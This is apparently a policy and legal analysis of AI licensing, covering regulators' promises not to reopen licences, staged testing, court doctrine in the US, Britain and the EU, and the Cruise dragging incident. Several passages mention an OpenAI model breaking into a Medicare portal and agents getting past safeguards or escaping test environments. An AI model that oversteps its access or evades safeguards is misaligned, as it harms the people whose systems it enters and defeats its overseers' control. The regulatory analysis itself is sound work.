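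In theory, then, compensation is the best remedy for the chilling effect. The regulator could also pay the 0.76 as a subsidy at the start, which would have the same effect on the developer's decision. This assumes that neither payment affects the regulator's later choice. An agency that had to find 3.8 in its own budget might treat reversal as costing 9.8, and so leave in place a system that did harm of 4 per period.

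The example also assumes that the developer knows no more than the regulator when it applies. Suppose instead that it has private safety data showing its system is harmful. Under review, it would expect to earn 1 and then pay 6 for the reversal, so it would not apply. Under a promise never to reopen, it would earn 3. A developer that knew its system was beneficial would earn only 0.3 under either policy. The promise therefore appeals most to developers that know their systems are harmful, which the regulator least wants to license.

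Partial compensation doesn't have this flaw in the example. If the regulator paid 3.8 on reversal, a developer that knew its system was harmful would still lose 1.2 by applying. If the regulator paid back the whole reversal cost of 6, the same developer would make a profit of 1 by applying, selling the system for one period and waiting for the regulator to stop it.

### Do frontier developers need such a promise?

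Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that a promise not to review can help only if the firm gains less on average than society does in the cases where the regulator would let the project stand. In the example, the developer gains 0.1 and society gains 4 in those cases. If the firm gained as much as society, it would never turn down a project worth having, because it bears the same reversal cost that the regulator counts.

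Nobody has measured whether frontier AI developers meet this condition, but they probably do when their systems work well. Customers buy access to a model because it is worth more to them than the price, and competition keeps prices down. Other people may benefit from research done with the model without paying the developer. Even a system good enough to keep its licence does some harm to outsiders, for example through fraud, and this harm reduces the gap between the developer's gain and society's.

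Even when the condition is met, a developer needs the promise only if fear of reversal would otherwise keep it out. If the developer in the example earned about 0.42 per period from a beneficial system (roughly a tenth of the system's social value) instead of 0.1, it would go ahead under ordinary review. The public would then get 6.4 without any promise or compensation, and a promise never to reopen would reduce this to 3.6. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's own numerical example, where *h* is equally likely to take any value from −0.5 to 1, the chilling effect appears only if the firm's average profit is less than about a fifth of the average social value.

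A company that expects large revenues from its main model would probably release it even if the regulator might reopen its licensing terms. A promise not to reopen them is more likely to matter for a system with wide benefits and little commercial return, such as a specialised model for vaccine research. Developers that publish their models' weights may also keep only a small share of the value they create. But a regulator can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so a promise not to reverse the release would add little.

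A developer that applies for a licence to release a finished model has already paid to train it. It therefore weighs only its future revenue against the risk of reversal, and may go ahead even if it expects never to recover the cost of training. That risk would deter the company later, when it decided whether to train another model, so a regulator that looked only at applications could miss the effect.

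A regulator that reopens an AI licence might add conditions instead of banning the system. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point out that this can weaken or strengthen the case for a promise. If the new conditions replace a ban and leave the system profitable, the developer has less to fear. If the regulator can add conditions in cases where it would never have imposed a ban, the developer faces more frequent losses and has more reason to stay out. Safety conditions may well have the second effect, since a regulator would probably be quicker to require more monitoring than to ban a widely used model.

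### Tolerating mild harm

A regulator could also take a middle course between full review and none, by promising to reverse its decision only in serious cases. Suppose the 20 per cent chance of harm in the example is made up of a 15 per cent chance of mild harm (5 per period) and a 5 per cent chance of severe harm (25 per period). The average harm, when harm occurs, is still 10. If the regulator reverses its decision only when the harm is severe, the developer expects a profit of 0.44 and goes ahead. Welfare is 5.8, compared with 3.6 under a promise never to reopen and 6.4 under review with compensation, so the regulator gets most of the benefit of review without paying compensation.

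This promise is harder to keep than a promise of no review. When mild harm appears, leaving the system in place causes a loss of 10 and reversing the approval causes a loss of only 6, so the regulator is tempted to reverse it. It could justify the reversal by classifying the harm as severe. As Ottaviani and Wickelgren note, outsiders can easily see whether a regulator has reversed an approval, but they can't easily tell what standard it used, because the decision usually depends on judgment about many factors. Other developers would therefore have trouble telling whether the regulator had broken its promise.

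The difficulty seems likely to be worse in AI, where people disagree about how serious an incident is. The Medicare portal held no patient histories, which suggests the break-in did little harm, but a regulator could reasonably regard any unauthorised entry into a government system as severe. A rule tied to something outsiders can count, such as deaths or hours of lost service, would be easier to check but would not cover near misses.

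### When only the firm sees the outcome

So far the regulator has learnt the activity's social value automatically. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also consider a firm that learns it privately, while the regulator sees only how the firm behaves. A newly merged company might keep its prices low to persuade the regulator that the merger made it more efficient. An AI developer might similarly keep its agents away from customers' payment systems for the first year, giving up some sales to show that it expects the licence to remain valuable.

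The firm's behaviour in period 1 depends on what it has learnt about the activity. If the activity is very good, the regulator will let it continue whatever the firm does, so the firm can behave as it likes. If it is middling, the firm gives up some profit in period 1 to protect its profit in period 2. If it is bad enough, this sacrifice isn't worthwhile, so the firm takes what profit it can in period 1 and accepts the reversal. In the best case, the regulator can tell from the firm's behaviour whether to reverse, without learning *h* exactly. Ottaviani and Wickelgren call the firm's restraint a discipline effect. Where the restraint also benefits the public, as low prices do, the firm's private information makes review more valuable.

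The effect depends on firms earning more from the activity when it is better for society. In the worked example, the developer earns ten times as much from a harmful system, so it would have the stronger reason to imitate a safe developer, and restraint would not show that its system was safe. The same might be true of an AI system that makes money by encouraging people to depend on it, but not of one whose faults drive customers away. Even when profit and social value rise together, the regulator may accept a weaker signal, and some activities would then continue when it would be better to stop them.

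Ottaviani and Wickelgren contrast their result with a 2014 model by Kotowski and colleagues, in which firms with low compliance costs comply less so that the regulator will think compliance is expensive. This behavior is close to the ratchet effect. A developer might therefore respond to review by showing more restraint than it needs to or by making restraint look harder than it is. The first response is more likely if the regulator doubts that the system is safe, and the second if it doubts that the developer can afford stricter terms.

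A regulator can also have reason to promise strictness as a way to discipline developers. Suppose it announces that it will demand more restraint than it would require after seeing the results. Most middling firms then restrain themselves further, which benefits the public. Others give up on meeting the standard, and the regulator has to stop activities it would have preferred to allow. The promise is worth making if few firms give up. Developers would not welcome it, and the regulator would be tempted to relent.

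### Making reversal too expensive

A firm can protect itself without a promise from the regulator by making its activity hard to undo. After buying WhatsApp, Facebook began to integrate it with its own platform, which made a later break-up harder. An AI developer could encourage hospitals to build their record systems around its model, or it could withdraw older models that customers might have gone back to.

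In the worked example, the regulator reverses a system with a harm of 10 if the reversal cost is less than 20. A developer that raised the cost from 6 to 21 would no longer face reversal, and its expected profit would rise from −0.76 to 0.84, minus what it spent raising the cost. Welfare would be at most 3.6, as if the regulator had promised never to reopen the licence. If the harm were 20, the developer would have to raise the cost above 40, and society would lose at least 2.4.

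Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that a firm free to choose its reversal cost after approval will set it higher than is best for society. The firm doesn't always choose the highest possible cost, because it would pay more whenever the regulator still reversed. It has more reason to raise the cost when other people bear it. If the hospitals paid for switching to another model, the developer could deter the regulator at little expense to itself.

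The regulator could stop this by promising to revoke the licence of any developer that made reversal too costly, but it would have to set the limit in advance. Some integration is useful to customers, and an outsider can't easily tell which part is meant to deter the regulator. Blocking the system at the start may be better. When a system has a negative average value, as it does with a harm of 20, the regulator should allow it only if the system can be stopped at a low enough cost after the regulator learns more. In the example, the regulator should refuse permission if reversal would cost more than 28.

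### Approval, withdrawal and liability

Ottaviani and Wickelgren model neither lawsuits nor the testing a firm does before it applies. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) includes both. In its model, a firm pays for tests, and the evidence builds up gradually. The firm can abandon the product or put it on the market, where further evidence may lead to its withdrawal. The regulator has up to three tools: a standard of evidence for approval, a standard for withdrawal, and a penalty for each day a harmful product stays on the market.

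The best combination of penalty, approval and withdrawal rules depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If it doesn't benefit them, a penalty equal to the full harm is enough, because the firm then bears every gain and loss and makes the right decisions by itself. If others benefit somewhat, the regulator should set approval and withdrawal at the levels it would choose if it ran the firm, and use a smaller penalty to discourage excessive testing of poor products. If others benefit a lot, the firm tests too little because it would keep only a small part of the gain. The regulator should then drop the penalty and make approval and withdrawal more lenient.

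A penalty and a withdrawal order can take the same product off the market on the same day but affect testing differently. The penalty takes money from the firm while a bad product is on sale, so the firm expects to earn less from the whole project and gives up earlier. A developer's willingness to test therefore depends on both how much it expects to pay and when it expects to lose its licence.

The case for leniency depends on the regulator keeping a promise, made at the start, to leave some products on the market after the evidence has turned against them. Henry and colleagues simply assume that it can. They also assume that withdrawal costs nothing and that test results are public. They consider the second reasonable for drugs because companies must reveal clinical trial results. Neither of these two assumptions fits frontier AI well. For instance, a developer may know of poor results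 that it has never published.

Henry and colleagues argue that real regulation is much as their model predicts, because agencies in industries such as aviation and drugs are rather lenient. This is weak evidence that leniency is wise, because an agency that lacked staff or favoured the companies it regulated would also rarely order a withdrawal. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that an unlimited subsidy for testing could produce the ideal result without leniency. But the government would have to raise the money, and firms would have to be honest about the cost and value of their inventions, so the regulator would still face the problem of private information.

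### Test first, decide later

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a working paper not yet peer reviewed, gives a more encouraging result. In its model, a developer has built an AI system that may harm people who don't use it. The developer is more optimistic about this risk than the regulator, and the regulator doesn't know how optimistic the developer is. A tax on actual damage fails because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much. A tax adjusted to the developer's stated beliefs also fails, because the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to reduce its bill.

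Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy. If the risk is low enough, the regulator allows full release immediately. Otherwise it limits the system to a test on a small number of users. It then allows full release if the results suggest that the benefits exceed the harm to everyone, and orders withdrawal if they don't. The policy achieves the best possible outcome "without commitment" and without the regulator learning what the developer believes.

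The best test size depends on what the regulator expects to gain from the test. Let *N* be the number of possible users and *κ* the number of test users needed to guarantee an informative test. A test on *μ* users is informative with probability (*μ*/*κ*)^*α*, where *α* is between 0 and 1. A lower *α* makes small tests more likely to be informative. Let *Λ* be the expected future gain per person from making an informed decision, divided by the expected net loss per test user. The best test size is *κ*(*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1−*α*)), up to a maximum of *κ*.

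With a million possible users, *κ* = 10,000, *α* = 0.5 and *Λ* = 0.01, the regulator should allow 2,500 test users, which gives an even chance of learning something. A developer that thought *Λ* was 0.02 would want 10,000. Since every developer in the model wants a larger test than the regulator does, a limit of 2,500 has the same effect on all of them, and the regulator doesn't need to know which developers are most optimistic.

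The regulator also has no promise to break. In the second stage it does whatever looks best given the results, which is exactly what it would have announced at the start. This seems to contradict the ratchet effect, but the model leaves out the conditions that produce it:

- Everyone sees the test results, so a developer can't hide a failure or make a safeguard look expensive.
- The developer's secret is an opinion about the risk, and the regulator would not change its decision if it learnt that opinion. In the ratchet models the secret is a fact that the regulator would use.
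- The developer has already built the system, so the model doesn't ask whether the prospect of withdrawal would have discouraged it from doing so. Tests have no fixed cost either.
- Withdrawal is free, so a developer doesn't risk a large loss by entering the test.

Guerreiro and colleagues say that the regulator's main problem in their model is learning about a risk that neither side understands, not extracting hidden information from the developer. They think that making developers pay for actual damage works well when developers know much more than the regulator and disagree with it less. A regulator worried about private safety data is closer to that situation than to the one in which their main result holds.

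The assumption that results are public is probably the hardest to satisfy. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) instead assumes that trade-secret protection often stops regulators from seeing how a company built its model and may leave them with only black-box access. If the developer also runs the test, it can influence the result by choosing which users to include, what period to cover and which incidents to report.

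Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real case of limited release and describe it as a way to learn about risks before wider release. Under the project, Anthropic announced restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. The project shows that a developer may choose to begin with a small group, which Guerreiro and colleagues say many people found implausible when the paper was first presented. It is weaker evidence about the second stage, in which a regulator has to see the results and be willing to order a withdrawal.

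### Harm that nobody can undo

One objection to all these policies is that an AI system might do catastrophic damage before anyone could review it. The regulator would learn of the danger only from the disaster, when compensation and the power to reopen the licence would be irrelevant. On this view, debating when to reverse approvals distracts from the decision that matters, which is whether to allow the system at all.

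The models address part of this objection. When a decision is irreversible, the regulators in Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model and in Guerreiro and colleagues' model both block any activity whose expected value is negative. Even where reversal is possible, a large enough harm in period 1 rules out approval. In the worked example, compensated review stops being worthwhile once the harm exceeds 42 per period, because one period of harm would outweigh everything the public could hope to gain. The regulator therefore needs to consider a promise only for systems that pass this earlier test.

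This reply depends on the regulator having a reasonable estimate of the probability of disaster. Suppose a system would normally be worth 12 in total but might cause a catastrophe that nobody could stop, with a loss of 30,000. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected value is about 9 and the regulator should allow the system. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected value is about −18 and it should refuse. For a new kind of AI system, a regulator may have no good way to tell these probabilities apart, and the formula does not help with that.

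Starting with a small test would help if the damage grew with the number of users, as Guerreiro and colleagues assume. That is plausible for a system that gives bad medical advice, since 2,500 users would suffer much less harm in total than a million, but less so for an agent that breaks out of its test environment or a stolen model. The OpenAI model that broke into the Medicare portal had no public users. For such dangers, the regulator would have to approve the development and internal use of a system, when it would know even less about what the system could do.

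Warning signs may also come before some catastrophes. An agent might get past its safeguards several times without doing much damage, or internal tests might show a dangerous ability before anyone misused it. The power to reopen the licence would then be worth far more than in the worked example, because the regulator could act before the main harm. A promise never to reopen would give up that chance. If the regulator feared that reopening would deter good projects, it could keep the power and offer compensation.

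## Whether the law lets a regulator bind itself

A developer would have more reason to trust a regulator's promise if it could go to court when the regulator broke it. A simple argument suggests that no court could help:

- A safety regulator's duty to protect the public comes from a statute.
- An agency cannot bargain away a duty that the legislature gave it.
- The legislature cannot make the promise binding either, because it cannot bind its successors.

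If this argument is right, a promise to keep licensing terms only describes what the regulator intends today. Courts in the United States, Britain and the European Union accept much of the argument, and they seldom let an earlier promise stop a government from acting on a danger. But they sometimes make the government compensate the other party for breaking the promise, or hear that party's case before acting.

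### Testing the argument

An agency has only the powers that a legislature has given it, so it usually cannot promise to overlook a danger that its statute requires it to address. An American court applied this reasoning to nuclear plants in litigation over "backfits", the upgrades that a regulator orders after licensing. But a statute can also give an agency the power to make promises. The two most relevant American cases, one about banks and one about pesticides, both involved such a statute.

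American law strongly supports the claim that safety cannot be bargained away. In the leading modern case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996), Justice David Souter traced the claim through more than a century of decisions. In one of them, Mississippi had granted a company a charter to run lotteries, then outlawed lotteries a year later. The company argued that its charter protected it, but the Court ruled in 1880 that a legislature cannot bargain away its "police power", the general power to protect health, safety and public order. In 1914 the Court added that a legislature cannot give this power up even by express grant. Lawyers call this the reserved powers doctrine. It developed in cases about state governments, and Souter left open whether it applies to the federal government in the same way.

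The claim that a legislature cannot bind its successors is less secure. The English jurist William Blackstone stated it in 1765 as a consequence of Parliament's supremacy, but American legislatures are subject to a constitution. When Georgia tried to rescind land grants made by an earlier legislature, the Supreme Court stopped it in 1810, partly because the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that a legislature can repeal any general law, but held that it cannot undo what people have already done under that law. The ban on impairing contracts applies only to states, but Congress can also create rights that later Congresses must honour. A licence with fixed terms resembles the lottery charter more than the land grants, because it limits what the government may do about the holder's future conduct.

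American courts also apply a rule of interpretation called the unmistakability doctrine, under which a government gives up a sovereign power only if it does so in unmistakable terms. An Apache tribe that had leased land to oil companies could later tax their production, because the leases did not mention tax. Congress could abolish California's right to withdraw its employees from federal Social Security, even though the state had an agreement granting that right. An AI licence that stated only that it was valid for five years would hardly exempt a developer from a safety rule introduced in the second year.

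### Winstar: new rules and a bill for damages

About 435 American savings and loan associations, known as thrifts, failed between 1981 and 1983, more than their federal insurer could afford to close. Federal regulators persuaded healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones by offering favourable accounting terms. A buyer that paid more than the fair value of a thrift's assets could record the difference as an asset called supervisory goodwill and count it towards the capital it had to hold against losses.

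Congress banned the practice in 1989, after a House committee concluded that accounting gimmicks were masking the industry's condition. Three thrifts that had relied on the goodwill sued for breach of contract. Regulators had seized and liquidated two of them for having too little capital, and the third had survived by raising private money. The case resembles a licensing dispute in which the regulator grants lenient terms and the government later decides they are unsafe.

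The U.S. Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the government had to pay damages. Souter, writing for four justices on this point, read the contracts as a kind of insurance, in which the regulators promised to bear the loss if the law changed but did not promise that Congress would leave it alone. The thrifts had not asked for an exemption from the new capital rules, and paying damages would not prevent the government from regulating, so neither the reserved powers doctrine nor the unmistakability doctrine barred damages.

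Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for three justices, including himself, who agreed with the result, thought Souter's distinction was artificial because almost any contract amounts to a promise to pay if one doesn't perform. He would have applied the unmistakability doctrine, and he found the government's promise clear enough to satisfy it. A developer negotiating with a regulator would want a contract that met both tests, with an express promise about future rules and an express statement of who pays if those rules change.

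Damages also must not amount to an exemption from the law. Souter's example was a tax exemption. If a court ordered the government to refund the tax, it would in effect block the tax. By the same reasoning, an AI developer with a suitable contract might recover the cost of a monitoring system required by a new rule, as long as it still had to install the system. But it could not expect the government to refund a fine for ignoring the rule.

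The government also relied on the sovereign acts doctrine, which protects it when a general law happens to obstruct one of its contracts. Souter and two other justices thought that the 1989 law did not qualify, because much of its effect was to release the government from bargains it regretted. Four justices agreed that the defence would fail even if the law did qualify, because everyone had known that capital rules might change and the contracts settled who would bear that risk. AI safety rules are at least as likely to change, so a regulator that had agreed to bear the risk would struggle to argue that a new rule was unforeseeable.

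Winstar applies only partly to AI licences. The thrifts had taken on debts that would otherwise have threatened the federal insurer, and a statute allowed the insurer to guarantee the thrifts against loss. Most licence applicants give the government nothing comparable. A developer could argue that it gave its private safety data in exchange for the promise, but that argument would be weak if the law already required it to hand over the data. An agency without authority to guarantee developers against loss also could not make the kind of promise the thrifts enforced.

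### Monsanto: safety data submitted for a licence

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is closer to the problem of private safety data. A company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it, and must submit test data with its application. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. It objected to a 1978 law that allowed the EPA to use one company's data when judging a competitor's application and to disclose much of the data to the public.

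Monsanto argued that this was a "taking" of private property, for which the government owed compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The Court agreed that data could be property if state law protected them as trade secrets. Whether the EPA would be taking that property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, and Congress had changed the law twice.

| Date of submission | What the pesticide statute provided | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
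|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about the use or disclosure of safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | No disclosure of trade secrets, and no use of them for a competitor's application without consent | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients; payment by competitors for most other use within 15 years; disclosure of most safety data | No, if the EPA kept to the statute |

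For the earliest data, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The Court replied that the Act did not guarantee confidentiality, because Congress could authorise disclosure later. Given the long-standing public concern about pesticides, a company should have realised that Congress might. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed. The government's policy until 1970 had been to keep the data confidential, and she thought a criminal penalty created at least as strong an expectation as the 1972 promise. Her objection is persuasive about what companies actually expected, but the majority wanted an express promise.

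The 1972 law made such a promise. A company could mark its trade secrets when it submitted them, and if the EPA agreed that they were trade secrets, it could not publish them or use them for a competitor. The EPA wanted to limit this protection mainly to formulas and manufacturing processes, but the promise was worded broadly, and companies won court rulings that extended it to safety data. Those rulings stopped the EPA from disclosing much of the evidence behind its own decisions. Congress responded with the 1978 law, so the broad promise lasted six years.

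After 1978, Monsanto knew the conditions before it submitted data. The Court held that giving up data on known conditions in return for a registration was not a taking, as long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Monsanto kept submitting data and expanding its research after the law changed. This is some evidence that weaker protection need not drive a company away. It is not evidence that companies would disclose as much if they had a choice, because Monsanto could not register a new pesticide without submitting data.

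Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the EPA from applying the new provisions. A lower court had permanently barred the agency from doing so, but the U.S. Supreme Court set that order aside. Monsanto had to go through arbitration with any competitor that used its data, and could claim money from the government if the result did not cover its loss. It also had to show that the data were trade secrets under Missouri law, that it had marked them as such, and that the EPA's action conflicted with the 1972 promise.

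The promise in *Monsanto* concerned secrecy and exclusive use. It did not prevent the EPA from using Monsanto's data to judge Monsanto's own pesticides, and the same 1972 law let the agency suspend or cancel registrations. The case is therefore good authority for a developer that wants its data kept from competitors, but of little help to one that wants to keep its licensing terms after the data reveal a danger.

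Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, has tried to use the same constitutional protection against a California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that the law covers models released since 2022, before it existed. That could strengthen the company's claim, since it could not have known of the duty when it built those models. But in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had described its supposed trade secrets too abstractly, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the appeal judges also seemed sceptical at a hearing on 18 November.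 They had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The dispute is about telling the public what went into a model, so it will not settle what a regulator may do with confidential test results. The company also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes this argument as the greater threat to other disclosure laws. If a court accepted it broadly, the public might learn less about AI systems even though no regulator had broken a promise.

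### Britain: an open mind and a fair hearing

Britain has no constitutional rule like the one that stopped Georgia, so Parliament can override any promise about a licence. British courts also limit what agencies can promise. Under the rule against fettering discretion, a public body that Parliament has left free to use a power as circumstances require must not give up that freedom in advance. In *Ayr Harbour Trustees v Oswald* (1883), the trustees had taken land under a statutory power and tried to reduce the compensation by promising never to build on it. The House of Lords held that they could not make that promise, because Parliament had given them the power for the harbour's benefit.

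The rule lets an agency have a policy. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords let the ministry keep its policy as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A regulator could therefore adopt a policy of leaving AI licences unchanged for three years, but it would still have to consider evidence that one of the systems had become dangerous.

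British courts also protect some expectations that public bodies have created. A company relying on this protection needs a clear assurance with no relevant qualification. The court then often requires the body to give notice, consult, or hear objections before going back on the assurance, and occasionally rules the change itself unlawful. In *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a few severely disabled people a home for life in a particular building and later decided to close it. The Court of Appeal ruled the closure unlawful because no overriding public interest justified breaking the promise.

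An AI developer would struggle to get the same result. The promise in Coughlan was to a few vulnerable people, and keeping it mainly cost money. Keeping a promise to leave a dangerous system on the market would put strangers at risk, and public safety is the kind of interest that usually outweighs an expectation. An expectation also cannot oblige an agency to act against its statute. A court might cancel a decision that the regulator made without consulting the developer, but the regulator could then consult the developer and impose the same terms.

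British law also gives companies a weaker right to compensation than Winstar does. During the First World War, British officials assured the Swedish owners of a ship, the *Amphitrite*, that it could leave port again if it brought an approved cargo, but then refused to let it leave. In 1921 a judge rejected the owners' claim for damages, holding that the government could not by contract limit its freedom of action in matters concerning the welfare of the state. Later judges and scholars have questioned how widely the decision applies, and British governments do pay for breaking ordinary commercial contracts. But disappointing a company's legitimate expectation does not by itself entitle the company to damages.

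### The European Union: undoing the past or changing the future

The EU's courts distinguish between cancelling an approval retroactively and ending it only for the future. They also consider whether the approval was lawful when the authority gave it.

An EU institution generally cannot retroactively cancel a lawful approval that gave the holder rights. It can cancel an unlawful one, as the Court of Justice accepted in *Algera v Common Assembly* (1957), but it must act within a reasonable time. How long is reasonable depends on the circumstances, so an authority that knew of a defect and did nothing for years may have to leave past transactions alone. Under later cases, it must also consider how far the holder was entitled to rely on the approval.

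Ending an approval for the future is easier, particularly where the legislation provides for it. Suppose an authority lawfully approved an AI system in 2027 and learnt of a serious danger in 2028. It could stop further sales, but it could not normally treat the 2027 sales as unlicensed. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a manufacturer challenged the EU's withdrawal of authorisation for an antibiotic in animal feed. The court upheld the withdrawal even though scientists had not proved that the product spread resistance to humans, because the institutions had enough scientific evidence of a risk to act as a precaution.

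Compensation is also hard to get in the EU. A company that sues an EU institution must usually show a sufficiently serious breach of the law, so it tends to get nothing if the withdrawal was lawful. Some foreign investors can also seek compensation through investment arbitration. National authorities apply their own countries' rules on withdrawal, which can be more generous.

### What a right to damages would change

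American contract law therefore comes closest to giving a developer a promise that the regulator must pay damages for breaking. Courts normally set contract damages to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. In the previous section's example, a regulator that broke a promise never to reopen a harmful system's licence would owe the developer 8, which is the reversal cost of 6 plus the lost profit of 2.

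The public is better off than under an unbreakable promise, since the regulator can still stop the harm. But if the regulator treated the 8 in damages as its own cost, it would act only when the harm exceeded 7 per period instead of 3. Justice Souter acknowledged in the U.S. Supreme Court that such agreements may deter needed regulation by making it more expensive. Paying the damages from a fund outside the agency's budget would reduce the problem, although the government as a whole would still have to pay.

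Full damages also still give developers a reason to apply when they know their systems are harmful. Such a developer would make a profit of 3, the same as if the regulator had kept its promise. A contract with a right to damages therefore needs some way to exclude developers that hid what they knew.

### A licence obtained by incomplete disclosure

All three legal systems give less protection to a company that misled the authority. In American contract law, a party that obtains a contract through a fraudulent or material misrepresentation usually cannot enforce it. In Britain, a court ruled in *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents* (1990) that a taxpayer can rely on an official's assurance only if it first disclosed all the relevant facts. In *SNUPAT v High Authority* (1961), the EU's Court of Justice treated false or incomplete information from the company as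 a standard reason for cancelling a decision retroactively.

These rules could discourage the developer in the example. Suppose that it forfeits its damages, and so loses 5, if the regulator can prove that it concealed the harm, but still makes 3 if the regulator can't. It would stay out if it thought the chance of proof was above 37.5 per cent. The chance may be lower than that when the evidence consists of internal messages and test logs that only the company holds.

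Proof is harder still because an incomplete disclosure can be innocent. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, expects many models to show new capabilities and weaknesses after approval, even when the developer has tested them carefully. The Medicare break-in falls between concealment and ignorance. If OpenAI had applied for a licence in July, its application would have left out the break-in, which was recorded in its logs but which its staff hadn't yet discovered. The regulator could have called the application incomplete, and OpenAI could have said that it had disclosed everything it knew.

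A regulator that wanted to escape a promise would also have reason to look for omissions. Every frontier developer has far more logs than it could submit, so the regulator could nearly always find one. If any omission cancelled the promise, it would give even an honest company little protection. The licence could instead list the tests and records that the developer must disclose, state how thoroughly it must search its logs, and remove the protection only for omissions that would have changed the regulator's decision. An independent tribunal could decide whether an omission met that standard.

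The terms would also have to cover a developer that finds its own mistake. If it lost its right to damages by correcting an old application, it would have a reason not to report the error, much as a developer under the ratchet effect has a reason not to look for cheap safeguards. The regulator could let it keep that right if it reported an innocent omission within, say, 30 days of finding it. The regulator could still suspend the licence if the correction revealed a danger.

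## On what grounds a licence is reopened

A developer that hides a fault and a developer that reports one promptly can both lose their licences over the same fault. Other developers will respond differently depending on why the regulator acted. It may reopen a licence on any of five grounds:

- The developer misreported or withheld data.
- New evidence changed the estimated risk.
- The product changed.
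- The standard changed.
- Political preferences changed.

If the developer withheld safety data, honouring the old terms would reward concealment, because the regulator granted those terms without fully understanding the system. The developer has only a weak claim that it relied on them fairly. Its customers may have a stronger claim, since they usually knew no more than the regulator did.

If the evidence is new to everyone, the developer has hidden nothing, and keeping the terms protects the money it spent in reliance on them. But keeping them also leaves the public exposed to a risk the regulator now knows about. The regulator often can't tell whether the developer already knew of the evidence. Keeping the terms whenever it is unsure would protect honest developers but also reward those that hid what they knew.

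A developer that retrains its model or gives it new tools has changed what the regulator approved. The developer can fairly rely on the old terms for the old version. But if it passed off a large change as a routine update, extending those terms to the new version would reward concealment. If every small update reopened the licence, however, developers might put off security fixes.

When the standard changes, the regulator has decided that a risk it used to accept is now too high. Honouring the old terms then protects developers who relied on them without rewarding anyone for hiding information, which is partly why the US has special "backfit" rules for nuclear plants. The hardest case is when the standard rises because of what one developer disclosed about its own costs. Tightening that developer's terms produces the ratchet effect, in which developers hide low costs to avoid stricter terms.

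The case for keeping a promise not to change licensing terms is strongest when only political preferences have changed. A new government may want more or fewer AI systems in use without having learnt anything new about their safety. Keeping the terms then protects developers who relied on them, without rewarding anyone for hiding information. But a government can usually find a safety reason for what it wants, so a promise not to reopen licences for political reasons gives little protection unless someone independent checks the stated reason.

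Some proposals for AI licensing do not separate these grounds. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), a single-author blueprint for machine-readable certificates, suggests revoking or suspending a certificate after a serious incident, drift in the model's behaviour or a change in regulation. None of these examples depends on the developer's honesty, so a developer that reported an incident could lose its certificate as easily as one that hid it.

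### Who has to prove what

A regulator can reopen a licence by tightening, suspending, revoking or refusing to renew it. The burden of proof varies between legal systems, but there is a usual pattern.

| Form | Effect | Usual burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening | The licence continues with stricter conditions | The regulator justifies the new condition, and the developer then shows that it complies |
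| Suspension | The activity stops for a time | The regulator shows an urgent reason, often on limited evidence, and the developer then shows that it has fixed the problem |
| Revocation | The licence ends early | The regulator establishes a legal ground, although some statutes make the developer prove safety |
| Non-renewal | The licence ends on its expiry date | The developer shows that it still qualifies |

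The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its model cannot help anyone attack a power grid, and the regulator's tests suggest that it can. The licence is more likely to remain in force if the regulator has to prove danger than if the developer has to prove safety. A short licence therefore gives the regulator much of the power of revocation, because the developer has to make its case again each time the licence expires.

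American law already takes some account of a licence holder's conduct. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency generally has to warn the holder in writing and give it a chance to comply before suspending or revoking its licence. The agency can skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully. It can also skip them if public safety requires it, however honest the holder has been.

### Cruise and the video

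Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from the California Department of Motor Vehicles. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

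Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. The company later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the blogger Dan Luu summarises the firm's report. An engineer told colleagues about the movement at 3.45 am, and at 6.28 am Cruise posted a 45-second video of it to an internal channel. More than 100 employees knew before the day's meetings with officials, according to Cruise's published findings. The company planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself", so nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

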